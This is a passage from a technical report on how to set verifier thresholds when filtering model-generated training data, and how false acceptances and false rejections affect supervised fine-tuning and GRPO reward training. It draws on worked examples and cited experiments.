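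The verifier in this example is better than many real ones. Its area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random correct output scores higher than a random wrong one, is 0.92. *UniScale* (2026) measured 0.81 for its verifier on 105,840 samples from 210 questions. If scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.81 means that the average scores of correct and wrong outputs are only about 1.2 standard deviations apart. The fivefold-cost threshold would then accept only 7 of the 200 correct outputs, along with 1 wrong one.

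Even that may be optimistic, because an AUROC calculated over many tasks partly reflects how well the verifier tells easy tasks from hard ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a judge of software patches on SWE-bench Verified had an AUROC of 0.79 over all tasks together but 0.75 within tasks.

### The best point on the ROC curve

On the ROC curve, the cost rule puts the best threshold where the slope equals β. Lowering the threshold slightly from x raises T and F in proportion to f_c(x) and f_w(x), so the slope at x is the likelihood ratio f_c(x)/f_w(x). At stricter thresholds the curve is steeper than β, and loosening the threshold adds enough correct outputs to make up for the added wrong ones. At more lenient thresholds the curve is shallower than β, and loosening the threshold further adds too few correct outputs to do so.

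This also works for a verifier with only a few settings. The three hypothetical settings in the first section had T and F of 0.50 and 0.01 (strict), 0.70 and 0.02 (medium), and 0.90 and 0.10 (lenient). The slope is 50 from accepting nothing to the strict setting, 20 from strict to medium, and 2.5 from medium to lenient. At a base rate of 0.2, β is four times the cost ratio, which gives these ranges:

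| Cost of a false acceptance, relative to a false rejection | Best choice |
|---|---|
| 0.03 to 0.625 | Lenient |
| 0.625 to 5 | Medium |
| 5 to 12.5 | Strict |
| Above 12.5 | Accept nothing |

(Below about 0.03, accepting everything is best.)

A verifier that only outputs "accept" or "reject" has a single point on the curve, and using it as a filter is better than accepting nothing only if T/F is at least β at that point. The language-model judge from the first section has a T of 83.8% and an F of 33.6%, so its T/F is 2.5. At a base rate of 20%, its accepted outputs are worth using only if a false acceptance costs less than about 0.6 times as much as a false rejection. At a base rate of 50%, they are worth using if a false acceptance costs up to 2.5 times as much.

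### What the Youden threshold assumes

W. J. Youden proposed the index J = T − F in 1950 as a summary of a diagnostic test, and the threshold with the highest J is a common default. J stops rising where T and F increase at the same rate, so the Youden threshold is the point where the ROC curve has a slope of 1. It is the cost rule with β set to 1, which means

C_FA / C_FR = p / (1 − p)

At a base rate of 50%, the Youden threshold weights the two errors equally. At 20%, it gives a false acceptance a quarter of the weight of a false rejection, and at 2%, 1/49 of the weight. A developer who uses it on tasks hard enough to have a 2% base rate is therefore treating the loss of one correct output as just as bad as training on 49 wrong ones, probably without meaning to.

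The Youden threshold accepts every output whose score raises its probability of being correct above the base rate, however slightly. Youden's J can be useful for comparing verifiers, but it's a poor default for a filter when most outputs are wrong.

### Capping the false acceptance rate

Because costs are hard to estimate, developers often set a target instead, such as a cap on F. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) chooses the share of incorrect calibration samples that may pass, sets the reward model's threshold to match, and then measures T and F on held-out problems. The held-out measurement matters because a threshold fitted to one sample of wrong outputs may let through a larger share of the next. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) sets targets for both types of error and sends ambiguous cases to a stronger verifier.

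A cap on F is convenient because it needs no base rate, but for the same reason it can't guarantee clean data. In the worked example, capping F at 1% puts the threshold at 2.33. The verifier accepts 74 correct outputs and 8 wrong ones, for a precision of 90%. If the base rate were 2%, the verifier would accept 7 correct outputs and 10 wrong ones under the same cap, for a precision of 43%. The implied cost ratio would also change, from about 3.5 to about 0.3. A cap makes most sense when the base rate is fairly stable, or when the main worry is a particular kind of wrong output that should almost never be accepted.

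### Setting a precision target

A precision target takes the base rate into account. Rearranging the definition of precision shows that reaching a target π requires

T/F ≥ (π / (1 − π)) × ((1 − p) / p)

For 95% precision, the first factor is 19. At a base rate of 20%, the second factor is 4, so T/F must be at least 76. At a base rate of 2%, the second factor is 49, so T/F must be at least 931.

In the worked example, a threshold of 2.75 gives a T/F of 76. The verifier accepts 45 correct outputs and 2 wrong ones out of 1,000, so the developer must generate about 21 outputs per accepted output. At a base rate of 2%, the threshold would have to be 4.14. The verifier would then accept only 1.6% of the correct outputs, and the developer would need to generate about 2,900 outputs for each one it accepted.

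A precision target also implies how much worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection. At a base rate of 20%, the 95% target is the best choice if a false acceptance is about 8 times as harmful. If a developer thinks it is closer to twice as harmful, the target is too strict.

### Filling a quota by sampling more

Many developers keep generating until they have a certain number of accepted outputs. This makes false rejections less harmful, but it doesn't help with false acceptances. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *Inference Scaling fLaws* that more attempts can't separate false acceptances from correct ones.

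*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures the extra sampling a stricter threshold requires by 1/yield, the average number of outputs needed for one acceptance. In the worked example, collecting 1,000 training examples takes about 3,400 outputs at the Youden threshold, 6,200 at the equal-cost threshold and 15,000 at the fivefold-cost threshold.

The cost rule still applies, with different costs. Let the cost of generating and checking one output be 1, and let k be the harm from a wrong output that takes up a place in the training set. Let λ be the average total cost of filling a place, including the expected harm from wrong outputs:

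λ = (1 + k(1 − p)F) / yield

Rejecting a correct output incurs a loss of λ, because the developer has to fill its place again. Accepting a wrong output does harm k but saves λ, so the net loss is k − λ. The cutoff for the probability that an output is correct is therefore 1 − λ/k, which the developer can find by trying different thresholds and choosing the one with the lowest λ.

If a wrong output is as bad as 100 extra generations, the lowest λ in the worked example is about 22, which gives a cutoff of 78%, a precision of 90%, and about 12 attempts per place. If it is as bad as 1,000 extra generations, the cutoff rises to 94%, the precision to 97%, and the attempts per place to about 33. The cutoff is still much less extreme than that level of harm might suggest, because replacing a rejected output also takes many attempts.

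This calculation assumes that the developer can keep sampling and that one correct output is as good as another. If the number of attempts per task is limited, a strict threshold can leave many tasks with nothing. For a single model and a fixed base rate, Iyengar's formula for the chance of ending up with a correct output after N attempts is

precision × (1 − (1 − yield)^N)

The next table applies it to the worked example. Each task gets one output, picked at random from those the verifier accepts.

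| Threshold | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Youden | 17% | 55% | 57% | 57% |
| Equal costs | 12% | 64% | 77% | 77% |
| Fivefold cost | 6% | 46% | 90% | 93% |
| 95% precision | 5% | 37% | 87% | 95% |

The best threshold gets stricter as the number of attempts grows. Iyengar found the same pattern with a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, where a language model estimated the probability that each patch was right. With one attempt per issue, accepting only patches rated at 0.5 or higher cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. The best results came from no filter with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more. The experiment selected answers to submit, and submitting nothing counted as a failure. In training, leaving out an example may do less harm than including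 a wrong one, which would favour stricter thresholds than these.

Allowing more attempts per task also has a drawback when tasks differ in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues generated 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and submitted the first one that passed the original tests. A correct program earned 1 point, an incorrect one lost a set penalty of between 0 and 8 points, and submitting no program earned 0. With a penalty of 4 points, all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown scored best with a limit of five attempts or fewer, even though no points were deducted for extra attempts. The models soon solved the easy tasks, and a program that passed the tests on the remaining hard tasks was more likely to be wrong.

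A quota can therefore fill up with errors on tasks the model can't solve. If the base rate on a task is zero, the fivefold-cost threshold in the worked example still has a 27% chance of accepting at least one wrong output in 50 attempts, and a 71% chance in 200. Limiting attempts per task reduces this risk.

### One threshold for easy and hard tasks

The same problem arises whenever one threshold covers tasks of very different difficulty. The next table shows precision in the worked example at three base rates, with the score distributions unchanged.

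| Threshold | Base rate 2% | Base rate 20% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youden | 10% | 57% | 84% |
| Equal costs | 22% | 77% | 93% |
| Fivefold cost | 50% | 93% | 98% |
| 95% precision at a base rate of 20% | 61% | 95% | 99% |

High overall precision can hide low precision on hard tasks. Suppose a developer generates 10,000 outputs, half on easy tasks with a base rate of 38% and half on hard tasks with a base rate of 2%. The overall base rate is 20%, and a threshold of 2.75 gives a precision of 95%, as planned. On the easy tasks, the verifier accepts 431 correct outputs and 9 wrong ones. On the hard tasks, it accepts 23 correct outputs and 15 wrong ones. The hard tasks supply only 8% of the training set but more than half of its errors, and the model needs good examples most on these tasks.

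A developer can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each difficulty band based on that band's base rate, or by calibrating the verifier's probabilities within each band and applying one cutoff to all bands. Both methods are stricter on hard tasks, so fewer hard tasks will have any accepted outputs. If a correct output on a hard task is worth more than one on an easy task, C_FR should be higher for the hard band, which partly offsets the lower base rate. A later section covers how much these rare outputs are worth.

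The verifier's error rates can also vary with difficulty. Iyengar found that T and F for a pool of language-model judges had rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.65 with task difficulty on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The judge of software patches was more lenient on easy issues. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, the weaker verifier's scores were less decisive on the hardest competition maths problems, so the method sent more cases to the stronger verifier.

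These differences affect the choice of threshold. In the SWE-bench Verified experiment, Iyengar chose thresholds using a small labelled sample and tested them on other issues. Averaged over different numbers of attempts, thresholds based on one overall T and a model of F fell 2.36 percentage points short of the best choice in hindsight, hardly better than the 2.62-point shortfall from always using 0.5. Allowing the base rate, T and F to vary together from issue to issue reduced the shortfall to 0.33 points.

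### Resetting the threshold when the model changes

Training raises the base rate, which by itself calls for a more lenient threshold. In the worked example, the equal-cost threshold falls from 1.69 to 1.00 when the base rate rises from 20% to 50%. But, as the previous section showed, a verifier may also accept more of a stronger model's wrong outputs, which calls for a stricter threshold.

Iyengar tested this second effect with 19 reward models scoring maths solutions by the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 reward models accepted a larger share of the bigger model's wrong answers. Iyengar then reset the threshold for each version so that 90% of its correct answers passed. Only 9 of the 19 then accepted more of the bigger model's wrong answers, which is about what chance would produce. The reward models separated right answers from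 wrong ones about as well for the bigger model, but its scores were all shifted upwards. If the same shift happens between rounds of training, a fresh audit and a new threshold would largely correct it.

When a program must pass every software test, there is no threshold to adjust. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed were still more likely to be correct if a stronger model wrote them. This is possible because a stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs.

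### The precision that a verifier can reach

A stricter threshold can't always deliver the precision that a developer wants. Dorner and colleagues prove that the limit depends on the slope of the ROC curve at its strict end, where F approaches zero. If T also approaches zero there and the slope approaches s, precision approaches

sp / (sp + (1 − p))

The slope is the likelihood ratio, so s measures how strong the evidence from the highest scores is. In the worked example, s has no upper limit because outputs with extremely high scores are almost never wrong. A developer can then reach any precision below 100% by generating enough outputs. If a verifier gives its top scores to some correct outputs and no wrong ones, it can reach 100% precision with a finite number of generated outputs.

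Real verifiers often can't be made strict enough to reach the target precision. Suppose a judge scores outputs from 0 to 10, and 30% of correct outputs and 1% of wrong ones get a 10. The strictest possible threshold accepts only 10s and has a T/F of 30. Precision then can't exceed 88% at a base rate of 20%, or 38% at a base rate of 2%. If the target is 95%, the developer needs a different verifier or a second check in both cases.

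Results at lenient thresholds are a poor guide to this limit. Dorner and colleagues prove that two verifiers can have identical accuracy at every threshold up to some level of strictness, after which one approaches 100% and the other approaches zero. If both ROC curves are concave (their slope never increases as F grows), accuracy can't fall as the threshold gets stricter, but it may still stop improving or rise to 100%.

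They also tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models as generators and judges. They had each judge score an answer from 0 to 10, usually five times, and averaged the scores. On grade-school maths problems, a judge with 4 billion parameters and one with 32 billion gave the same accuracy when the threshold was lenient and few answers were rejected. At stricter thresholds their accuracy clearly differed, so comparing them only at a lenient threshold would have wrongly suggested that the smaller judge was just as good.

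The highest scores can also be reliable on one kind of task and unreliable on another. Iyengar tested Weaver, a system that combines the scores of many verifiers, by submitting the solution it ranked highest. These solutions were right 86% to 93% of the time on competition maths, compared with about 81% when language-model judges chose. On GPQA they were right only about 43% of the time, worse than with a single call to a judge (46% to 49%).

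A developer who plans to use a strict threshold therefore has to audit the verifier at that threshold, which takes many labels. Suppose the verifier accepts 30% of correct outputs and the goal is 95% precision at a base rate of 2%. F, the share of wrong outputs the verifier accepts, then has to be below about 0.03%. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer would have to test the verifier on more than 9,000 independent wrong outputs and find that it accepts none of them.

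## What each error costs in one round of filtered training

To use the cost rule, a developer needs training experiments that measure how much harm each kind of error does. Zhou and colleagues ran the most direct ones, training the same model on equal-sized sets that contained different errors. Wrong examples harmed the model, but losing correct ones did almost no harm as long as other correct examples for the same task replaced them. Several other studies seem to contradict the finding about wrong examples, because their models learned nearly as much from wrong solutions as from right ones.

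### A strict and a lenient check with equal amounts of data

In the game-building experiments, a model had to write a complete project for the Godot game engine from a one-paragraph brief. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 111 reference projects and had it write eight new projects for each brief. Nearly all of these passed the lenient check from the first section, and 73 passed a strict check by launching without errors. Removing duplicates and keeping at most two projects per brief left 67 of the 73. The researchers added these to the reference projects and retrained the model from its original weights. For comparison, they did the same with 67 projects that had passed the lenient check, 54 of which failed the strict one.

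They tested each model on 25 briefs from four families of games that the training data had left out: horror, rhythm, puzzle and shooter.

| Added to the 111 reference projects | Clean launches on the new families |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% |
| 67 projects from the lenient check | 8.6% |
| 67 projects from the strict check | 13.6% |
| 8 projects from the strict check | 11.3% |
| 67 copies of reference projects | 5.6% |
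| 67 projects from the strict check, written by a later model | 22.4% |

The lenient check's errors eliminated the entire gain. Only 13 of its 67 projects worked, while training on 8 working projects and no broken ones raised the rate to 11.3%. The broken projects therefore seem to have harmed training, although 25 briefs are too few to be sure about a difference this small. Extra copies of the reference projects made the model worse, so the strict check's advantage did not come from longer training.

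Over two more rounds with the strict check, the rate rose to 30.9% and then 42.2%. When Zhou and colleagues repeated all three rounds with three random seeds, the final rate averaged 43.7%. The number of briefs with at least one accepted project grew from 48 to 77 and then to 101, out of 111.

The strict check does not test whether a game matches its brief. Based on estimates from a language-model judge not used in training, projects that both launched and followed their brief rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100. Clean launches, which the check does measure, rose faster, so the share of launching projects that followed their brief fell from about 57% to 34%.

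### Gains in proportion to precision

The programming experiments measured the effect of precision more exactly. Zhou and colleagues lightly fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 300 solutions to introductory problems from APPS, a collection of programming problems with test suites. They then built several training sets, each with 1,300 of the model's own programs. The sets had the same problems, the same number of programs per problem and the same reference solutions, and differed only in how many programs passed all the tests. To lower the precision, the researchers replaced passing programs with failing ones for the same problems.

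They trained on each set with 23 random seeds and tested the models on 470 other problems. The last column shows what the gain would be if it were exactly proportional to precision.

| Precision | Gain in accuracy (points) | Proportional gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 0.875 | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 0.75 | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 0.5 | 3.59 | 3.69 |
| 0.25 | 1.89 | 1.85 |

A set that was half correct produced about half the gain. No level of error was harmless, since even the set with a precision of 0.875 lost 1.07 points (95% interval 0.84 to 1.30). The pattern also held on the 320 test problems that the researchers added after settling their analysis, and for two filters that accepted programs passing only some of the tests.

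If the same relationship held for the three hypothetical settings in the first section, the lenient setting would gain 5.1 points, the medium one 6.6 and the strict one 6.8, all with the same number of accepted examples. Moving from lenient to medium would add 1.5 points and require 1.7 times as much sampling. Moving from medium to strict would add only 0.2 points and require 1.4 times as much sampling as medium.

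### Wrong examples compared with lost correct ones

Zhou and colleagues also tested false rejections and false acceptances separately. They sampled 48 programs per problem, which gave them more correct programs than they needed, and built sets of 944 examples with the same number for each problem. They imitated false rejections by hiding up to three quarters of every problem's correct programs and filling the set from the rest. They imitated false acceptances by replacing a quarter of the examples with programs that parsed but failed at least one test.

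| Errors in the filter | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of correct programs rejected | −0.03 | −0.74 to +0.63 |
| A quarter of the examples wrong | −1.58 | −2.23 to −0.95 |
| A 25% error budget, split evenly between the two | −0.87 | −1.56 to −0.18 |

Rejecting three quarters of the correct programs did less than half the damage of making a quarter of the examples wrong, even at the pessimistic end of the interval for rejection. In the mixed case, the wrong examples alone would be expected to account for 0.79 points, nearly the whole loss. This result is specific to filtering. The same researchers found that false rejections do more damage when the verdict is used as a reward, as the next section explains.

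Replacing a quarter of the examples with wrong ones also leaves fewer correct ones. A follow-up experiment separated the two effects by comparing three sets with the full 944 correct programs.

| Training set | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 708 correct programs | −0.91 | −1.86 to +0.06 |
| 708 correct programs, plus 236 repeats | +0.40 | −0.18 to +1.03 |
| 708 correct programs, plus 236 wrong ones | −2.17 | −3.02 to −1.46 |

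These figures let a developer who can't replace rejected outputs roughly compare the two errors. Losing 236 correct programs lowered the score by 0.91 points, and adding 236 wrong ones to the remaining 708 lowered it by another 1.27. A false acceptance was therefore about 1.4 times as harmful as a false rejection, which would put the probability cutoff for accepting an output at 58%.

The true ratio could be much higher. Training on the set of 708 also took a quarter fewer steps, which may explain its lower score. When repeats made up the missing steps, losing the correct programs did not measurably lower the score, and including the wrong ones lowered it by 2.57 points compared with the repeats. By that comparison, the developer should accept almost no wrong programs, as long as every problem keeps some correct ones.

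### When more sampling pays

A developer could try to make up for a lenient check by sampling more attempts per problem. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 8 or 32 attempts, using either the strict check or one that accepted programs passing at least half of the tests but not all. Each training set had 900 programs.

With the strict check, going from 8 to 32 attempts raised accuracy by 1.62 points. With the partial check, the change was 0.31 points and could easily have been chance (95% interval −0.47 to +1.17). Accuracy was 1.78 points higher with the strict check and 8 attempts than with the partial check and 32 attempts.

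This is probably because extra attempts mainly add problems for which the check accepted none of the first eight attempts. Such a problem enters the training set with a working program under the strict check, but with a wrong one under the partial check, because the partial check was designed to accept no fully correct programs.

Most lenient checks also accept correct programs, so the contrast would usually be smaller. But as the previous section showed, accepted outputs are wrong most often on problems that need many attempts, and *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that heavy sampling lets more of these wrong outputs into the training set.

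The experiments also allow a rough estimate of k, which the previous section used for filling a quota. It is the harm of one wrong example, measured in extra generations. In the precision experiment, 1,300 correct programs accounted for 7.39 points, or about 0.006 points each. With the strict check, 24 more attempts on each problem added 1.62 points. If this experiment used the same 1,500 training problems as the others, gaining 0.006 points took about 130 attempts, so k is about 130. The uncertainty in the 1.62 points alone gives a range for k of about 80 to 280. In the previous section's worked example, a k of 100 gave a cutoff of 78%, much stricter than the 58% for a developer who can't sample more.

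### Tasks that drop out altogether

Keeping the same number of examples for every problem isolates the effect of precision, but it also prevents these experiments from showing how much it hurts to lose a problem completely. If a problem has only two correct programs, a verifier that rejects three quarters of correct programs at random would reject both 56% of the time. Real verifiers may also reject the same unusual kind of solution every time, and then more sampling wouldn't help.

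*Hint Tuning* (2026) suggests that dropping tasks from the training set can hurt a model more than including wrong answers. A model trained on all 1,000 reasoning traces (written-out solutions) scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, a maths competition, while one trained on only the 421 traces with correct answers scored 43.3%. On another competition, HMMT 2025, the scores were 53.3% and 33.3%. The filter had mostly removed long traces on difficult problems. However, the unfiltered set was more than twice as large. Each competition also has only 30 problems, so the gaps are two and six problems.

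Losing tasks at random seems to matter less. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models on correct solutions to between 500 and 16,000 maths problems, sampling more solutions per problem when there were fewer problems. The models' average scores were almost the same. But a strict verifier is more likely to remove the hardest tasks, because they have the fewest correct outputs to lose.

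The size and type of model may matter too. Zhou and colleagues compared the two errors using one 4-billion-parameter model that wrote short programs, and their game experiments used models with up to 14 billion parameters. A larger model might be better at ignoring wrong examples, or it might copy them more faithfully.

### Learning from wrong solutions

The best evidence that wrong examples can help comes from distillation, in which a model trains on the outputs of another, usually more capable, model. Yu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B to generate 48,000 solutions to 3,000 maths problems. Of these, 22,222 had a correct final answer and 25,778 had a wrong one. They then trained four other models on each group. On five maths benchmarks, training on wrong solutions produced 94.7% as much improvement as training on correct ones.

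On the training problems, Qwen3-4B-Base, the version of the model before instruction training, improved by 21.5 points after training on wrong solutions and by 23.3 points after training on correct ones, so the models did not simply memorise the wrong answers. Adding five wrong solutions for each of 512 correct ones raised a smaller model's average score from 20.4% to 26.4%, but the benefit shrank as the number of correct solutions grew.

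*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) also found that 50 wrong solutions improved a base model's reasoning about as much as 50 correct ones. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on solutions from a smaller one. The larger model scored 53.5% when trained only on correct solutions, 50.3% when trained only on wrong ones, and 50.0% when trained on both.

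Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) found in *SERA* that verification made no significant difference for coding agents. They compared each software patch with a reference patch and varied how many of the reference's lines it had to contain, from none to all. But they used only three seeds per setting, which they say is too few to reliably detect differences below 2 to 3 points, so they could have missed an effect as large as the 1.58 points in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

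Some results point the other way. In *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025), a model trained on correct reading-comprehension traces did best on a test of social bias, and one trained only on incorrect traces did significantly worse. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that training on wrong solutions worked slightly better than training on correct ones for grade-school maths, but much worse for Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach an exact target.

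The next table compares maths results from Yu and colleagues, MATH and Countdown results from Chandra and colleagues, and programming results from Zhou and colleagues. The last column is the gain from wrong examples as a share of the gain from correct ones.

| Model and task | Before | Correct examples | Wrong examples | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, maths | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% | 102% |
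| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 12% | 23% | 19% | 64% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Countdown | 0% | 36% | 16% | 44% |
| Qwen3-4B, programs passing at least half the tests | 20.4% | 25.5% | 22.5% | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B, programs that only had to parse | 20.4% | 25.5% | 20.3% | None |

### Why wrong examples help in some experiments and not others

Much of the difference probably comes from how wrong the examples are. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a solution correctly cancels most of the terms in a long product but starts counting at 2 instead of 1. Its final answer is wrong, but most of its reasoning is worth learning. They note that many of their wrong solutions are nearly correct. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) had two language models grade the intermediate steps of samples of 10,000 wrong solutions. One rated the steps correct or mostly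 correct in 91% of cases and the other in 82%.

The programming results fit this explanation. Training on programs that passed at least half of the tests improved the model by 2.11 points. Training on programs that only had to parse left its accuracy unchanged and reduced the share of problems it could solve within eight attempts from 41.5% to 38.3%.

Chandra and colleagues tested the explanation directly by having a model write solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with correct solutions and trained Gemma-2-2B on the result. The model scored 12% on MATH before this training. Afterwards it scored 23% with no flawed solutions in the mix, 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when all were. Making half the examples flawed therefore removed 9 of the 11 points gained from correct solutions alone, whereas a proportional loss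 would have been 5.5 points.

The effect of verifier errors also depends on what the model still has to learn. The models in Yu and colleagues' study had much to gain from seeing long, organised reasoning, whatever its final answer. They improved about as much from training on problems they could already solve as from training on randomly selected ones, so new facts or answers were probably not the main benefit. Similarly, when Shen and colleagues removed the written reasoning from their coding examples, the agent's success rate fell from 41% to 23%, a far larger effect than any from verification. They suggest that verification may become necessary once a model has learned the skills it can from unverified examples.

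A model training on its own outputs already has its own style of reasoning, so it has less to gain from wrong examples. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) trained an already capable Qwen3-4B on its own solutions. Training on unfiltered code lowered its scores on two programming benchmarks, while training on code it had checked itself raised them by up to 4.2 and 6.7 points. However, Lee and Liang cite an earlier study in which unfiltered self-generated code helped. For a self-training loop, Zhou and colleagues' results are still probably a better guide than the distillation studies.

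Some apparent benefits of training on wrong examples may come from having more data or from a filter that rejects correct examples. In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), a model trained on all 264,207 agent runs solved 12.4% of command-line tasks, while one trained on only the 83,448 runs that passed their tests solved 5.1%. The filtered set was less than a third of the size. The tests may also have rejected many successful runs, because a language model wrote them and there were no reference solutions to check them against.

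*Terminal-Universe* (2026) found a different pattern on similar tasks. Training on only the runs that passed, instead of all runs, changed the score from 56.0% to 56.4% with easier training tasks and from 53.2% to 55.4% with harder ones, even though the filtered sets were smaller. The gain with harder tasks is about as large as the variation between test runs. But only about half of the runs on those tasks had passed, compared with 72% on the easier ones, so there were more errors to filter out.

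Studies also use "incorrect" to mean different things. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) paired incorrect reasoning with correct final answers. A verifier that checks only the final answer would accept these pairs. Models trained on them gave the most accurate final answers on one question-answering dataset, but their intermediate steps were less accurate than those of models trained on correct reasoning.

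An agent's mistake can be useful training data if the agent later fixes it. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that keeping only successful runs can remove examples of diagnosing and recovering from errors. For its multi-step tasks, *Terminal-Universe* kept only sessions with at least two steps that passed their tests. It cut off any failures at the end of a session but kept earlier ones that the agent had recovered from. About 70% of the kept sessions contained a repaired failure. A developer can therefore filter strictly on the final result without removing every mistake along the way.

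## When the verdict is used as a reward

False rejections do more harm when the verdict is used as a reward than when it is used as a filter, because training on the reward pushes the model away from the correct outputs that the verifier rejects. In Zhou and colleagues' filtering experiments, false rejections did almost no harm as long as other correct outputs could replace the rejected ones.

### From verdicts to training

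Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to get the output's advantage. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose four outputs in a group of eight are correct. With a perfect verifier, the correct outputs get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1. Rejecting one correct output changes its advantage from +1 to −0.77, and accepting one wrong output changes its advantage from −1 to +0.77, so the two errors are symmetric in this case.

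If all eight outputs for a task are correct, a perfect verifier gives them the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A single false rejection gives the rejected output an advantage of −2.65 and the others only +0.38, which trains the model against the rejected output even though it is correct. If all eight outputs are wrong, a single false acceptance gives the accepted output an advantage of +2.65. So false rejections can do a lot of damage on tasks the model has nearly mastered, and false acceptances on tasks it can hardly solve.

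### Why learning depends on J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived in *Rate or Fate?* how verifier errors affect GRPO on average. They assumed that errors are random, so the verifier accepts every correct output with the same probability T and every wrong output with the same probability F.

The average reward is then T for correct outputs, F for wrong ones, and equal to the yield for all outputs together. Because each reward is 0 or 1, its standard deviation is

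σ = √(yield × (1 − yield))

In a large group, the average advantage is (T − yield)/σ for correct outputs and (F − yield)/σ for wrong ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives

advantage gap = (T − F)/σ = J/σ

This gap determines how fast p, the share of correct outputs, changes:

rate of change of p = η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. One factor of p(1 − p) is there because training needs both correct and wrong outputs to compare. The other is there because a probability close to 0 or 1 is hard to move.

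Everything in this formula except J is positive, so the model improves if J is above 0, drifts without improving if J is 0, and gets worse if J is below 0. A task that the model never solves stays unsolved whatever J is, because there is no correct output to reinforce.

Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change the rate of learning but not its final result. As long as J is positive, p eventually approaches 1, though a J of 0.5 requires roughly twice as many training steps as a J of 1. This holds only if nothing else restrains the model. Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and training then settles at an accuracy that depends on J.

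The theory was tested by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with some of the verdicts flipped at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, with eight outputs per group. Accuracy was measured on 594 other problems, where the model started at 12.8%.

| T | F | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
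| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction at J = 0, as predicted. The fall to 0.2% may overstate the effect of J = −0.1, because the training software also gave zero reward to outputs that ran past the length limit, and these may have become more common as the model got worse.

Rad and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that the noisy runs would have caught up. Accuracy still differed widely when training stopped, and they don't say where the runs would have ended. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction that noisy runs catch up. It trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school maths with random verifier errors and increased the number of outputs per problem. The accuracy gap persisted even with much more computation.

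Other models can also behave differently from what J predicts. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, even though J was higher, at 0.4.

In another experiment, random rewards, for which J is 0, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark's problems. A rising score on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a verifier works.

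### Which error is worse at the same J

Rad and colleagues tested two settings with a J of 0.3. In one, the verifier made only false rejections, rejecting 70% of correct outputs, and the model reached 16.0%. In the other, it made only false acceptances, and the model reached 14.6%. So false acceptances did more harm, even though the verifier that made them accepted every correct output.

Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison at a J of 0.75 and found signs of the opposite result. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps on 50 programming problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. One version of the verifier rejected a quarter of the correct programs, and another accepted a quarter of the wrong ones. They used eight random seeds for each version.

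| | No errors | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with no learning signal | 48.8% | 36.7% | 14.1% |
| Average size of the gradient | 0.293 | 0.318 | 0.405 |
| True accuracy of outputs during training | 0.696 | 0.629 | 0.608 |

With a perfect verifier, nearly half of the groups provided no learning signal because all their outputs got the same reward. False rejections gave most of these groups a misleading signal. Updates were larger than with a perfect verifier, but they partly moved the model away from programs that worked. False acceptances affected these groups less, probably because many contained no incorrect programs to accept.

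It is unclear whether false rejections harmed the final model more than false acceptances did. Accuracy on 150 held-out problems was 1.90 points lower with false rejections, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from 5.08 points lower to 0.96 points higher.

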